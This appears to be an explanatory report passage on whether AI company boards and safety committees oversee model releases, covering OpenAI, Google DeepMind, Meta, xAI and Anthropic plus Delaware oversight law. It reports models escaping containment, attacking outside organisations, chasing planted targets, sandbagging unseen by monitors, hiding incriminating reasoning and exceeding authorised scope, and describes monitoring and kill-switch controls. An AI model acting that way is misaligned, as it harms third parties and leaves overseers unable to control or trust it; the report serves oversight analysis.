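Google DeepMind doesn't identify this function. It is probably the Launch Review forum, which, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), approves model releases. The report doesn't list the forum's members, so outsiders can't tell whether any are independent of the people who want the launch. The framework's governance section is three sentences long, and Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary that otherwise welcomes the latest version, calls it thin.

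Whoever makes the decision has a lot of discretion. If another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind doesn't require directors to approve this argument. The same unnamed function decides, and it can also let a small group of trusted testers use a model without the full assessment.

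Some directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sit with senior managers on the AGI Futures Council, which advises the board and management on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence. Its subjects include technical safety, so these directors may understand the tests better than the other directors do. But Google describes the council as separate from its launch reviews, and its members might never see the 26 break-ins.

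Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement*, the document it sends shareholders before their annual vote, names three members: Roger Ferguson, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, who chairs it; Marty Chávez, a former Goldman Sachs executive; and Robin Washington, a senior executive at the software company Salesforce. All three also sit on the audit committee and have long experience with financial risk. Chávez has a degree in computer science, but none of them has a listed background in testing AI models. The full board met eight times in 2025, so it would often have no meeting scheduled just before a launch.

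Alphabet also divides responsibility for AI. In a May 2026 shareholder filing, ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based investors, reported that Alphabet says its full board oversees AI along with the audit, risk and compensation committees. This could bring in more expertise, but it could also let each committee assume that another is reading the test results. In 2026, less than 4% of shareholder votes supported writing AI oversight into the audit committee's charter.

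### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta scored 75% for explaining how it makes release decisions, but company leaders make those decisions. Meta also commits to stop development if safeguards fail, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model could already break into the same networks, the commitment might not cover the invented model. A director who objected would be in a weak position, because Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chair and has long held most of the shareholder votes.

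Microsoft gives designated senior executives authority over AI risks and promises to retest models at least every six months. It also scored highest of the twelve on internal audit, at 50%, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether Microsoft's auditors examine the risks themselves or only check that staff followed the procedure. Amazon is more precise about who receives results. If a model passes a capability threshold, the report goes to the senior vice president responsible for developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel, but the framework doesn't list the board as a recipient.

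xAI scored 10% for its release procedure and 0% for reporting risks to senior management and the board. Its draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft thresholds for hacking. With those thresholds in place, a director could have asked why the company was selling a model that had passed them. Without them, the director would have to argue from scratch that the result was dangerous.

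xAI has since become part of SpaceX, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*. The directors at the top of the company therefore oversee rockets and satellites as well as AI models, which leaves them less time for test results unless they delegate the subject to a committee.

### Naver and DeepSeek

Naver's framework gives "final decisions" to the board or its risk management committee, a stronger role than OpenAI's framework gives the Safety and Security Committee. But it isn't clear whether Naver's directors decide on every release or only on problems that staff refer to them.

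Naver's directors also can't be sure of getting good information. The company plans to evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold, so it should have recent results. But it scored only 10% for reporting them to senior management and the board. The directors may have the power to block the hypothetical model without any right to be told how staff had tested it.

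Even less is public about DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. In 2024, companies at a summit in Seoul pledged to publish safety frameworks. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign the pledge and hadn't published frameworks when Stelling and colleagues did their study. Two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, had signed but not published. Outsiders have no stated threshold to compare DeepSeek's test results with and no description of who decides whether to release a model, though the company may test its models carefully. The decision before release is especially important at DeepSeek because it lets people download many of its models and can't take back the copies.

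### New committees under the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House, promising to give directors a larger role. Under the accord, each company should designate an independent board committee to oversee its safety controls, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The committee would receive reports from an internal team and an outside evaluator, and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

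The companies agreed on 3 December to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This could be a big change at Meta and xAI. But the meeting is planned to cover whether the company is complying with the accord, not whether a particular model is safe to release. A committee could find that the company tested the hacking model properly and reported the result on time, and still have no authority to delay the launch.

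The accord also has no penalties, and Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign it, although their leaders attended the White House lunch. Meta picks its independent committee from its board, and Zuckerberg's votes will still decide who sits on that board.

### DeepMind's negotiation with Google

DeepMind sought stronger independence long before the accord. Google bought the London start-up in 2014. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that the two companies had signed an agreement putting any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built under the control of an ethics board. Google did not publish the members' names.

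DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for a separate legal structure. One idea was to use a structure designed for nonprofits, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and brought it closer to the company's products.

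Timing probably explains much of this. In 2014, DeepMind's founders could refuse to sell unless Google accepted their conditions. Once Google owned the company and was covering its losses, it had little to gain by giving up control of research it had already bought. Anthropic's founders planned their trust before the largest investments arrived. OpenAI's nonprofit also came before its investors, and it kept control after pressure from two attorneys general. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that owners accept limits more readily to close a deal, or when a government insists, than as a later concession.

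### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta did give up some control voluntarily, though over a much narrower subject. In 2018, when the company faced heavy criticism over what it allowed on Facebook, Zuckerberg proposed an outside body for disputes about content. Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund the Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, and added $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take that money back if it dislikes a ruling, though the board will eventually need more. Unlike Anthropic's trust, Meta's doesn't elect any of the company's directors.

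The Oversight Board can order Meta to remove or restore a particular post, and Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. The board can only make recommendations on broader policy. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised the changes as hasty that April but couldn't reverse them.

They also have no say over releasing models. If someone used a Meta model to make a fake video, the members could decide whether it stayed on Facebook, but not whether Meta should have released the model.

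Meta's arrangement shows that a company can bind itself to outsiders' decisions when each decision does it little harm. The company may also benefit, since the outsiders take part of the blame for unpopular rulings. But delaying a model could lose it months of sales and give competitors a lead. To extend the arrangement to models, Meta would have to show outsiders its test results before a launch and accept that they might say no.

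## Have these bodies ever stopped or delayed a model?

No public record shows a board, committee or trust blocking a model that management wanted to release. AI companies held back several models and training runs in 2026, but public accounts describe these as the companies' own decisions and give no sign that an overseeing body forced them. The closest case to a confrontation was in 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive because they no longer trusted what he told them, but he returned within five days.

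### The joint review board and GPT-4

Before OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee, it reviewed risky releases with Microsoft, its largest investor, through a joint Deployment Safety Board. Despite its name, this was a review group, closer to today's Safety Advisory Group than to a board of directors.

Much of what outsiders know about the group comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. Musk sued in 2024, accusing the company and Altman of betraying its nonprofit mission, and the trial began in Oakland in April 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Several former directors and executives testified under oath, including Helen Toner, who said in a deposition that the group's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto, a journalist who reported live from the trial.

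Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the group evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). She didn't think the model was very dangerous, but she worried about the precedent, because OpenAI would need safety processes that people reliably followed by the time its models became more powerful.

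In 2024, another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, described the test to The New York Times. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied his account, saying that the test hadn't used any OpenAI model, but the company later confirmed that it had tried an early version of GPT-4 on some users without the group's review. Kokotajlo also said that the group did nothing to stop a wider launch once it learned of the test, though that claim rests mainly on his account.

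OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the group had approved. In late 2022, Altman told them it had approved three contentious changes to GPT-4, according to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Hagey writes that the directors learned about the India test by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

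A similar dispute arose over a later model. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman hadn't told the truth about whether the model needed the group's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, since Hagey describes the same dispute over it.

None of these accounts describes the group refusing a release. They describe a review that people could skip, and directors who found out only if they asked for documents or happened to meet an employee who told them.

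### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. The four were Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and they didn't mention any particular model.

Toner and McCauley later explained the decision to the jury in Musk's lawsuit, Fortune (2026) reports. McCauley testified that Altman wasn't forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure, in which a nonprofit board controlled a business, to work. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that the India test was one of the red flags that led to the dismissal. Another was that Altman, according to McCauley, had falsely told another director that she wanted Toner removed from the board, after Toner published a paper that implicitly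 criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the dismissal last. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Murati had just criticized Altman's conduct to the directors, but she supported his return because she believed the company was at risk of collapsing. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and later joined the Safety and Security Committee.

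Whether this counts as a safety decision is disputed. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. The firm's conclusion and the directors' testimony can both be true, because a director might have no objection to any particular model and still decide that she couldn't oversee the company if its chief executive gave her unreliable accounts of its safety reviews.

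The testimony is better evidence than most of what is public about AI boards, because the witnesses were under oath and their accounts broadly agree. But the former directors had a reason to defend their decision to dismiss Altman. Musk's lawyers used their testimony to attack Altman's credibility, and Musk runs a competing AI company. None of the testimony shows the directors trying to stop a release. GPT-4 had been on sale for eight months when they dismissed Altman, and it stayed on sale afterward.

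### The committee's review of o1

The Safety and Security Committee first reviewed a model, as far as is known, in September 2024. It examined the test results for o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and OpenAI's criteria for deciding whether o1 was fit to launch. OpenAI reported that the full board also reviewed the safety assessment.

OpenAI made this announcement on 16 September, four days after releasing an early version of o1. It didn't say when the committee did its review, so it's unclear whether the committee finished before the launch. OpenAI also made the committee independent of management in the same announcement, so the members who reviewed o1 may have included Altman, the chief executive.

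The only source is OpenAI's own statement. The statement is good evidence that a review took place, since the company would have had little reason to invent one. It doesn't show how closely the members looked at the results.

A year later, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. The lack of a veto in the public record therefore doesn't show that there hasn't been one.

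### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI hasn't publicly named and has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). Over the next three months, OpenAI held back several kinds of work, sometimes at the same time.

| When it started | What OpenAI held back | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
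| Right after the attack | Research runs in which models could run code or use tools with internet access | Some resumed fairly quickly under new controls, others only after changes |
| After the attack | Reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| After the attack | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Some was still on hold on 18 August |
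| 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Resumed on 1 October |
| Late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI still described the model as held back on 18 November |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards good attempts. This stage is risky because the model may learn that cheating earns a reward, and it often has real tools to cheat with.

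The first stop was an emergency measure, but the August decision about Astra followed from test results. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before, after several days of testing, that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

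OpenAI's response followed partly from its Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. Nobody had to overrule management to stop work on Astra that lacked those safeguards, because management was following its own policy.

OpenAI's two-week training pause went further. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework. It used the time to attack its own research systems to find weaknesses and to monitor more of its training. It also held back its largest run while it did smaller ones for evidence that the model would behave as intended. The company wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

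Both August posts describe the decisions as OpenAI's, and neither mentions the Safety and Security Committee. Altman and his senior staff most likely made them, since the framework assigns these choices to them. The committee might have pressed for the pauses, approved them afterwards or had nothing to do with them.

The committee may also be absent simply because its best-documented power is to halt a release, and most of these pauses were about training. Its approval right over safety and security might cover training too, but the known wording doesn't settle this. If management thought the right didn't cover training, executives may have informed the members without asking them to decide.

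OpenAI has given staff, rather than directors, a new power to stop work. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A committee of part-time directors couldn't act that fast. If the system works, on-call employees will order most of the stops at OpenAI, and directors will hear about them later, if at all.

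Management had its own reasons to slow down. OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, which exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and investigations. Its employees were also worried. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that 394 employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". These pressures could explain the pauses even if the committee had done nothing.

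Toner welcomed the August pause. She argued that pacing doesn't mean a fixed delay and that companies should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that market pressure could affect how long such efforts last. A committee with power over releases would be most useful when a competitor has launched something new and management no longer wants to wait.

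### The release of Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after delaying parts of its development and release for several weeks. A committee decision on Astra would have been more informative than one on any other model in this record, because the evidence was mixed.

Astra's hacking results were alarming, including a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during that test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

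The results for the model's behaviour were much better. OpenAI gave both models some of the hardest hacking tasks from the evaluation that led to the July attack, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding system. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra, although OpenAI has further filters for requests the model doesn't refuse.

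However, monitoring had become harder. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the launch, Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI said that it saw this mainly when it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra generally respected restrictions better than Sol.

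A cautious director could have argued for a delay because the new model had weakened monitoring, one of the three safeguards OpenAI had listed in August. Another director could have answered that Astra behaved better than Sol, which customers were already using, and that OpenAI planned to limit the most dangerous hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Both positions are reasonable, and the committee exists to make this kind of judgment.

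OpenAI's posts on 1 and 3 September don't mention the committee. The company promised in 2024 that its leaders would brief the committee on major releases, and Astra was one, so they probably briefed it. But OpenAI disclosed less about the committee's role in Astra, the first model it rated Critical, than about its role in o1.

### The September training pause

On 20 September, a research model in a restricted training environment used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. The first news reports gave different reasons for the pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connected it to agents that had explored government websites in unexpected ways. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that OpenAI's incident report linked it to the 20 September escape,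 in which the model had exploited a gap in internet address filtering. TechSpot also reported that a kill switch had failed.

TechSpot was probably right that the configuration error triggered the pause. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the same cause, and OpenAI's own dates are consistent with it. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

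Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, and used them to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The company reported that it hadn't found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A director might have asked about routes that were harder to exploit, since the models keep getting better at this kind of work.

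OpenAI disclosed the flaws, but it's unclear who decided that the repairs were good enough. The news reports attribute the decision to the company and don't describe any approval by directors. They also appeared on 24 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed, so it was probably too late for outsiders to object to the restart.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of OpenAI giving up a planned release because of test results. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped plans to release the model in October. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessors and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do to complete a task.

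OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision to journalists. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to balance that against the model staying within its instructions. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on keeping to what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. OpenAI didn't say whether it would continue to test GPT-6.1 internally, so employees might still have been using it even if customers couldn't.

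Holding back the new version had a real downside, because it could have fixed some of the things customers had criticised about the first Astra. The result also differs in kind from the 26 break-ins in the invented case, since the company held back GPT-6.1 because of how it behaved, not because it had crossed a threshold for a dangerous ability.

An executive gave the public explanation. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* likewise presents the decision as OpenAI's own. Jackson called it "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no government or other outsider had required it. He thought OpenAI deserved credit but argued that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

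Paul Christiano, who is very worried about losing control of AI, had joined the committee on 9 September, less than three weeks before the news broke. No public source connects him to the decision, and the test results Jain described would be a sufficient reason for it without him.

OpenAI said in November that it holds back models that need "more time" to meet its safety standards, and gave GPT-6.1 as an example. This sounds more like a delay than a cancellation, although OpenAI didn't give a new release date.

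### The dismissed safety researchers

In a different dispute in October, three safety researchers fired by OpenAI, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, addressed an open letter to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council, because these bodies have "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". OpenAI had fired them for allegedly sharing sensitive information with an outside safety organisation.

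OpenAI says the fired researchers broke its rules on confidential information. The researchers deny being behind a leak to the press, and they wrote that they coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with people outside the company, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right.

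The dispute matters here because the three were some of the best people a committee member could have asked whether the monitoring problem was serious enough to delay Astra. Korbak had looked for the cause of the decline in Astra's monitorability and was METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang had helped to lead the programme that writes OpenAI's safety cases. Wang wrote that OpenAI's leaders claimed to agree strongly with the letter. The committee doesn't appear to have answered it publicly.

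### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic also stopped some work in 2026. In July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The UK's AI Security Institute separately recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, such as trying to create fake online identities. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

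On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. There is no public evidence that its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust ordered these measures, though the trustees receive regular briefings and may well have known about them.

Tests can cause harm if a model escapes, but directors and trustees also depend on them to learn what the model can do. If the halt in evaluations had lasted long, they would have had to rely on older results while the company continued to develop its models.

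Anthropic had also limited the release of Claude Mythos to approved organisations. Management seems to have made this decision too, as it normally does for releases under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Mark Zuckerberg disclosed in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He was suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to show that companies could restrain themselves. Meta had reported that a model escaped from a restricted environment during testing, but it's unclear whether this was the model it delayed.

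Management and oversight would be hard to separate at Meta, even with better evidence. If the directors had wanted to delay Muse and Zuckerberg hadn't, they would have been opposing him, and his votes decide whether they keep their seats.

### Why the lack of vetoes proves little

Suppose two companies each plan ten launches. At the first, the executives know that the safety committee will refuse a dangerous model, so they drop two launches without asking, and the committee approves the other eight. At the second, the committee approves whatever it receives, so the executives submit all ten. Neither committee has ever vetoed a model, but only the first has prevented any dangerous launches.

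Outsiders could tell the companies apart only by the two launches that the first company abandoned, and they usually don't hear about abandoned launches. GPT-6.1 is a rare example of one that became public. OpenAI's executives may have dropped it because they expected the committee to refuse, but they could also have worried about customers, lawsuits or another embarrassing incident. Those other worries might have been enough on their own, so the decision doesn't prove that the committee works.

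A weak body may also have no vetoes on record because its members never try to block a launch. Since November 2023, OpenAI's directors have known that staff and investors can reverse even a decision to dismiss the chief executive. A director might save her objections for an emergency, or decide that a private request for more testing would probably achieve more than a vote. If management agreed, the launch might slip by two weeks, and the public record would show an ordinary delay.

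Vetoes may have happened in secret. Kolter wouldn't discuss whether his committee had used its power, and OpenAI could truthfully announce a committee refusal as the company's own decision.

The lack of vetoes by Anthropic's trust means even less, because the trustees have had few chances to cast one. There is no public record of Anthropic asking them to approve a Risk Report that relies on the danger posed by competitors' models, and the directors they elected have held a majority of the board for only a few weeks.

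## What does company law require of directors who see a dangerous result?

Delaware law requires directors to try in good faith to learn about serious risks and not to knowingly ignore clear warnings. It doesn't require them to stop a dangerous model, and a director who meets both duties can usually approve a release without personal liability, even if it ends badly. Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated in Delaware. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State and SpaceX in Texas, so somewhat different rules apply to their boards.

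Courts protect most decisions by directors through the business judgment rule. A judge presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed the decision would help the company, and doesn't ask whether the decision was wise. Courts defer in this way because bad decisions are hard to tell from bad luck in hindsight, and because directors who feared being sued over every loss would avoid reasonable risks. Delaware also lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith.

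The business judgment rule doesn't help directors much when they did nothing, because there is no decision to protect. The duty of oversight covers that situation. Directors breach it if they never really try to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

### Ice cream and aeroplanes

Lawyers call these lawsuits Caremark claims, after a health-care company that paid about $250 million in the 1990s over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Stockholders sued the directors, arguing that they should have noticed the payments. In 1996 the judge, William Allen, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that a board must try to make sure important information reaches it in time. He called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

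For years stockholders usually lost such suits. In 2006, Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's rule but rejected a claim against the directors of a bank that had paid $50 million over breaches of an anti-money-laundering law. The bank had put considerable resources into compliance, so its directors had at least tried to make it follow the law.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Chief Justice Leo Strine let a claim go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after three people died in an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium. According to the complaint, managers knew of five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014 but didn't tell the board. The only food safety news in the board's 2014 minutes was that an outside audit had gone well. The board met in February 2015, six days after Blue Bell learned that Texas health officials had also found listeria in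 its samples, but the directors didn't discuss the finding.

The directors answered that Blue Bell followed food regulations, gave its staff safety manuals and hired auditors. Strine replied that this showed only what managers had done. The board had no safety committee, no regular time for discussing safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. He considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that sold almost nothing but ice cream.

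To defend themselves, an AI company's directors would therefore have to show how test results reached them, and having a large testing team wouldn't be enough. Dangerous abilities are probably a mission-critical risk at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose main business is AI models. A court might be less sure about Amazon, where models are one product among many.

The next major case followed two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2021, Judge Morgan Zurn allowed a claim that Boeing's board had made no good-faith effort to set up its own system for monitoring safety, Fortune (2021) reports. She said that passengers and their families were the main victims, but that company law also recognises the company and its stockholders as victims.

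The parties settled before trial. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, recounts that the settlement brought Boeing $237.5 million. The company also had to create a safety committee of independent directors and have at least three directors who knew about aviation, engineering or product safety. The money went to Boeing, not the families, because the stockholders had sued on the company's behalf. In both this case and Blue Bell, the judges decided only that the claims were strong enough to continue, not that the directors were liable.

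Zurn wrote her 2026 opinion about a second lawsuit. In January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing jet at about 15,000 feet because workers hadn't replaced four bolts. This time the board had discussed safety at every meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The stockholders filled 95 pages with warnings from the directors' own reports. Zurn thought the reports mostly showed that the system was working, and she dismissed the case.

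Some of the warnings were about problems that had lasted for years. Workers kept wrongly certifying that they had completed manufacturing steps, and in 2023 management told directors that its efforts hadn't yet produced much improvement. Zurn still didn't infer bad faith, because management was investigating the causes and retraining staff. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) that the board had also agreed to slow production for safety.

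*Duty of Oversight* (2026), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, says Delaware courts had seemed more open to oversight claims for several years before Zurn's ruling. The ruling confirms that these claims remain very hard to bring. A warning counts as a "red flag" only if it is so clear that ignoring it implies the directors knew they were failing in their duty. It must also point to the kind of harm that followed.

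### A committee that approves the release anyway

Suppose a company's safety committee reads that the invented hacking model has passed the threshold. The company's policy requires a filter for attack requests before release, and the filter isn't ready. The committee approves the release anyway. Two months later, criminals use the model against a chain of hospitals, the company loses several large customers, and stockholders sue the directors. These facts would matter:

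| | Would expose the directors | Would protect them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their response to the result | They moved on without asking anything | They questioned the testers and ordered closer monitoring of customers |
| What the release broke | A law, and they knew it | Only the company's own policy |
| Their reason for approving it | They wanted the sales and believed the safeguards would fail | They believed, perhaps wrongly, that the other safeguards were enough |
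| What went wrong later | The kind of attack the test had warned about | Something the test had nothing to do with |

A committee with all the facts in the middle column would be in a similar position to the directors of Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive allegedly broke mine safety laws on purpose to cut costs. In 2011, a Delaware judge thought stockholders had a plausible case against the directors. Zurn later called the facts of that case extreme.

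Directors' liability for releasing a model after a dangerous test result could depend on whether they broke a law or only a company policy. Zurn separates legal risks from business risks. Directors can't choose to break the law, but they have wide discretion to take lawful risks, and she quotes a 2022 ruling that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. A capability threshold is usually a company's own promise, so a court might treat the release of a model that crossed one as a lawful business risk that turned out badly. California now requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so directors who knew the release broke that rule would face greater legal risk.

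Directors would be in a stronger legal position if managers had hidden the result from them. Strine cites a case that failed in which managers had deliberately kept information from an audit committee's directors. Directors who stopped asking for results because they didn't want to know wouldn't have this protection, since consciously failing to monitor the system is itself a breach.

Stockholders would also have to show that too few directors could judge the matter fairly before they could bring the claim themselves. The claim belongs to the company, so its directors normally decide whether to bring it. In Blue Bell's case, the result depended partly on one director who owed his career to the chief executive's family. A board of independent directors may be better at overseeing safety, but it also makes it harder for stockholders to sue.

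### What public benefit status changes

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit, the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Anthropic describes its public benefit as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's directors must follow a stricter rule in safety decisions and consider only the mission.

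The Delaware Code also protects directors who do this balancing. A director satisfies her duties to the company and its stockholders if she informed herself, had no personal interest in the decision, and didn't choose something that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. If the committee had delayed the hacking model and lost $200 million in sales, stockholders would have had little chance of winning a lawsuit over the loss.

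Directors of an ordinary company could usually delay the model too. The business judgment rule would protect them if they thought a disaster would cost the company more than the delay. But they would need to justify the delay as serving the stockholders' long-term interests, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation can openly accept a loss to protect other people.

A Delaware court tested this protection in July 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, which lends to international students. MPower was running short of cash when two of its lenders offered a rescue that could raise their stake from about 25% to 85%. They would pay $2.25 a share by cancelling debt, although MPower had sold shares at $15.50 in 2021. Holders of more than half the stock objected and demanded a vote. A committee of independent directors approved the deal without a vote, and the court dismissed the stockholders'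 lawsuit, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (Glover and Korn, 2026).

The stockholders had complained only about the committee's search for a better price, and the judge suggested that they also needed to challenge what the directors knew about the other two interests. An AI company's directors should therefore understand the sales forecast, the danger to outsiders and the effect on the company's mission before they vote. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) advises boards to record in their minutes how they considered each interest. A careless board could write one boilerplate sentence for each, but Glover and Korn think the quality of the discussion will still matter.

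Glover and Korn also warn against reading too much into the ruling. The stockholders had conceded that the committee was independent and hadn't been grossly negligent, and they hadn't asked for the company's records before suing. A better-prepared lawsuit might go further, and a higher court could disagree.

The protection applies equally to directors who delayed the hacking model and to directors who released it because they thought it would help defenders more than criminals. A director whose bonus depended on the launch might not qualify, because he would have a personal interest. A board that had never set up a way to hear about test results probably wouldn't qualify either, because the protection covers decisions and that board wouldn't have made one.

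Even directors who fail to balance the three interests might not have to pay damages. A company's charter can excuse directors from some damages, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. For this purpose, the Delaware Code doesn't treat a failure to balance the interests as either one, as long as the directors had no conflict of interest and the charter doesn't say otherwise.

### Who can sue

Only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a listed company, they need 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it, whichever is less. The threshold is therefore $2 million at any listed company worth more than $100 million.

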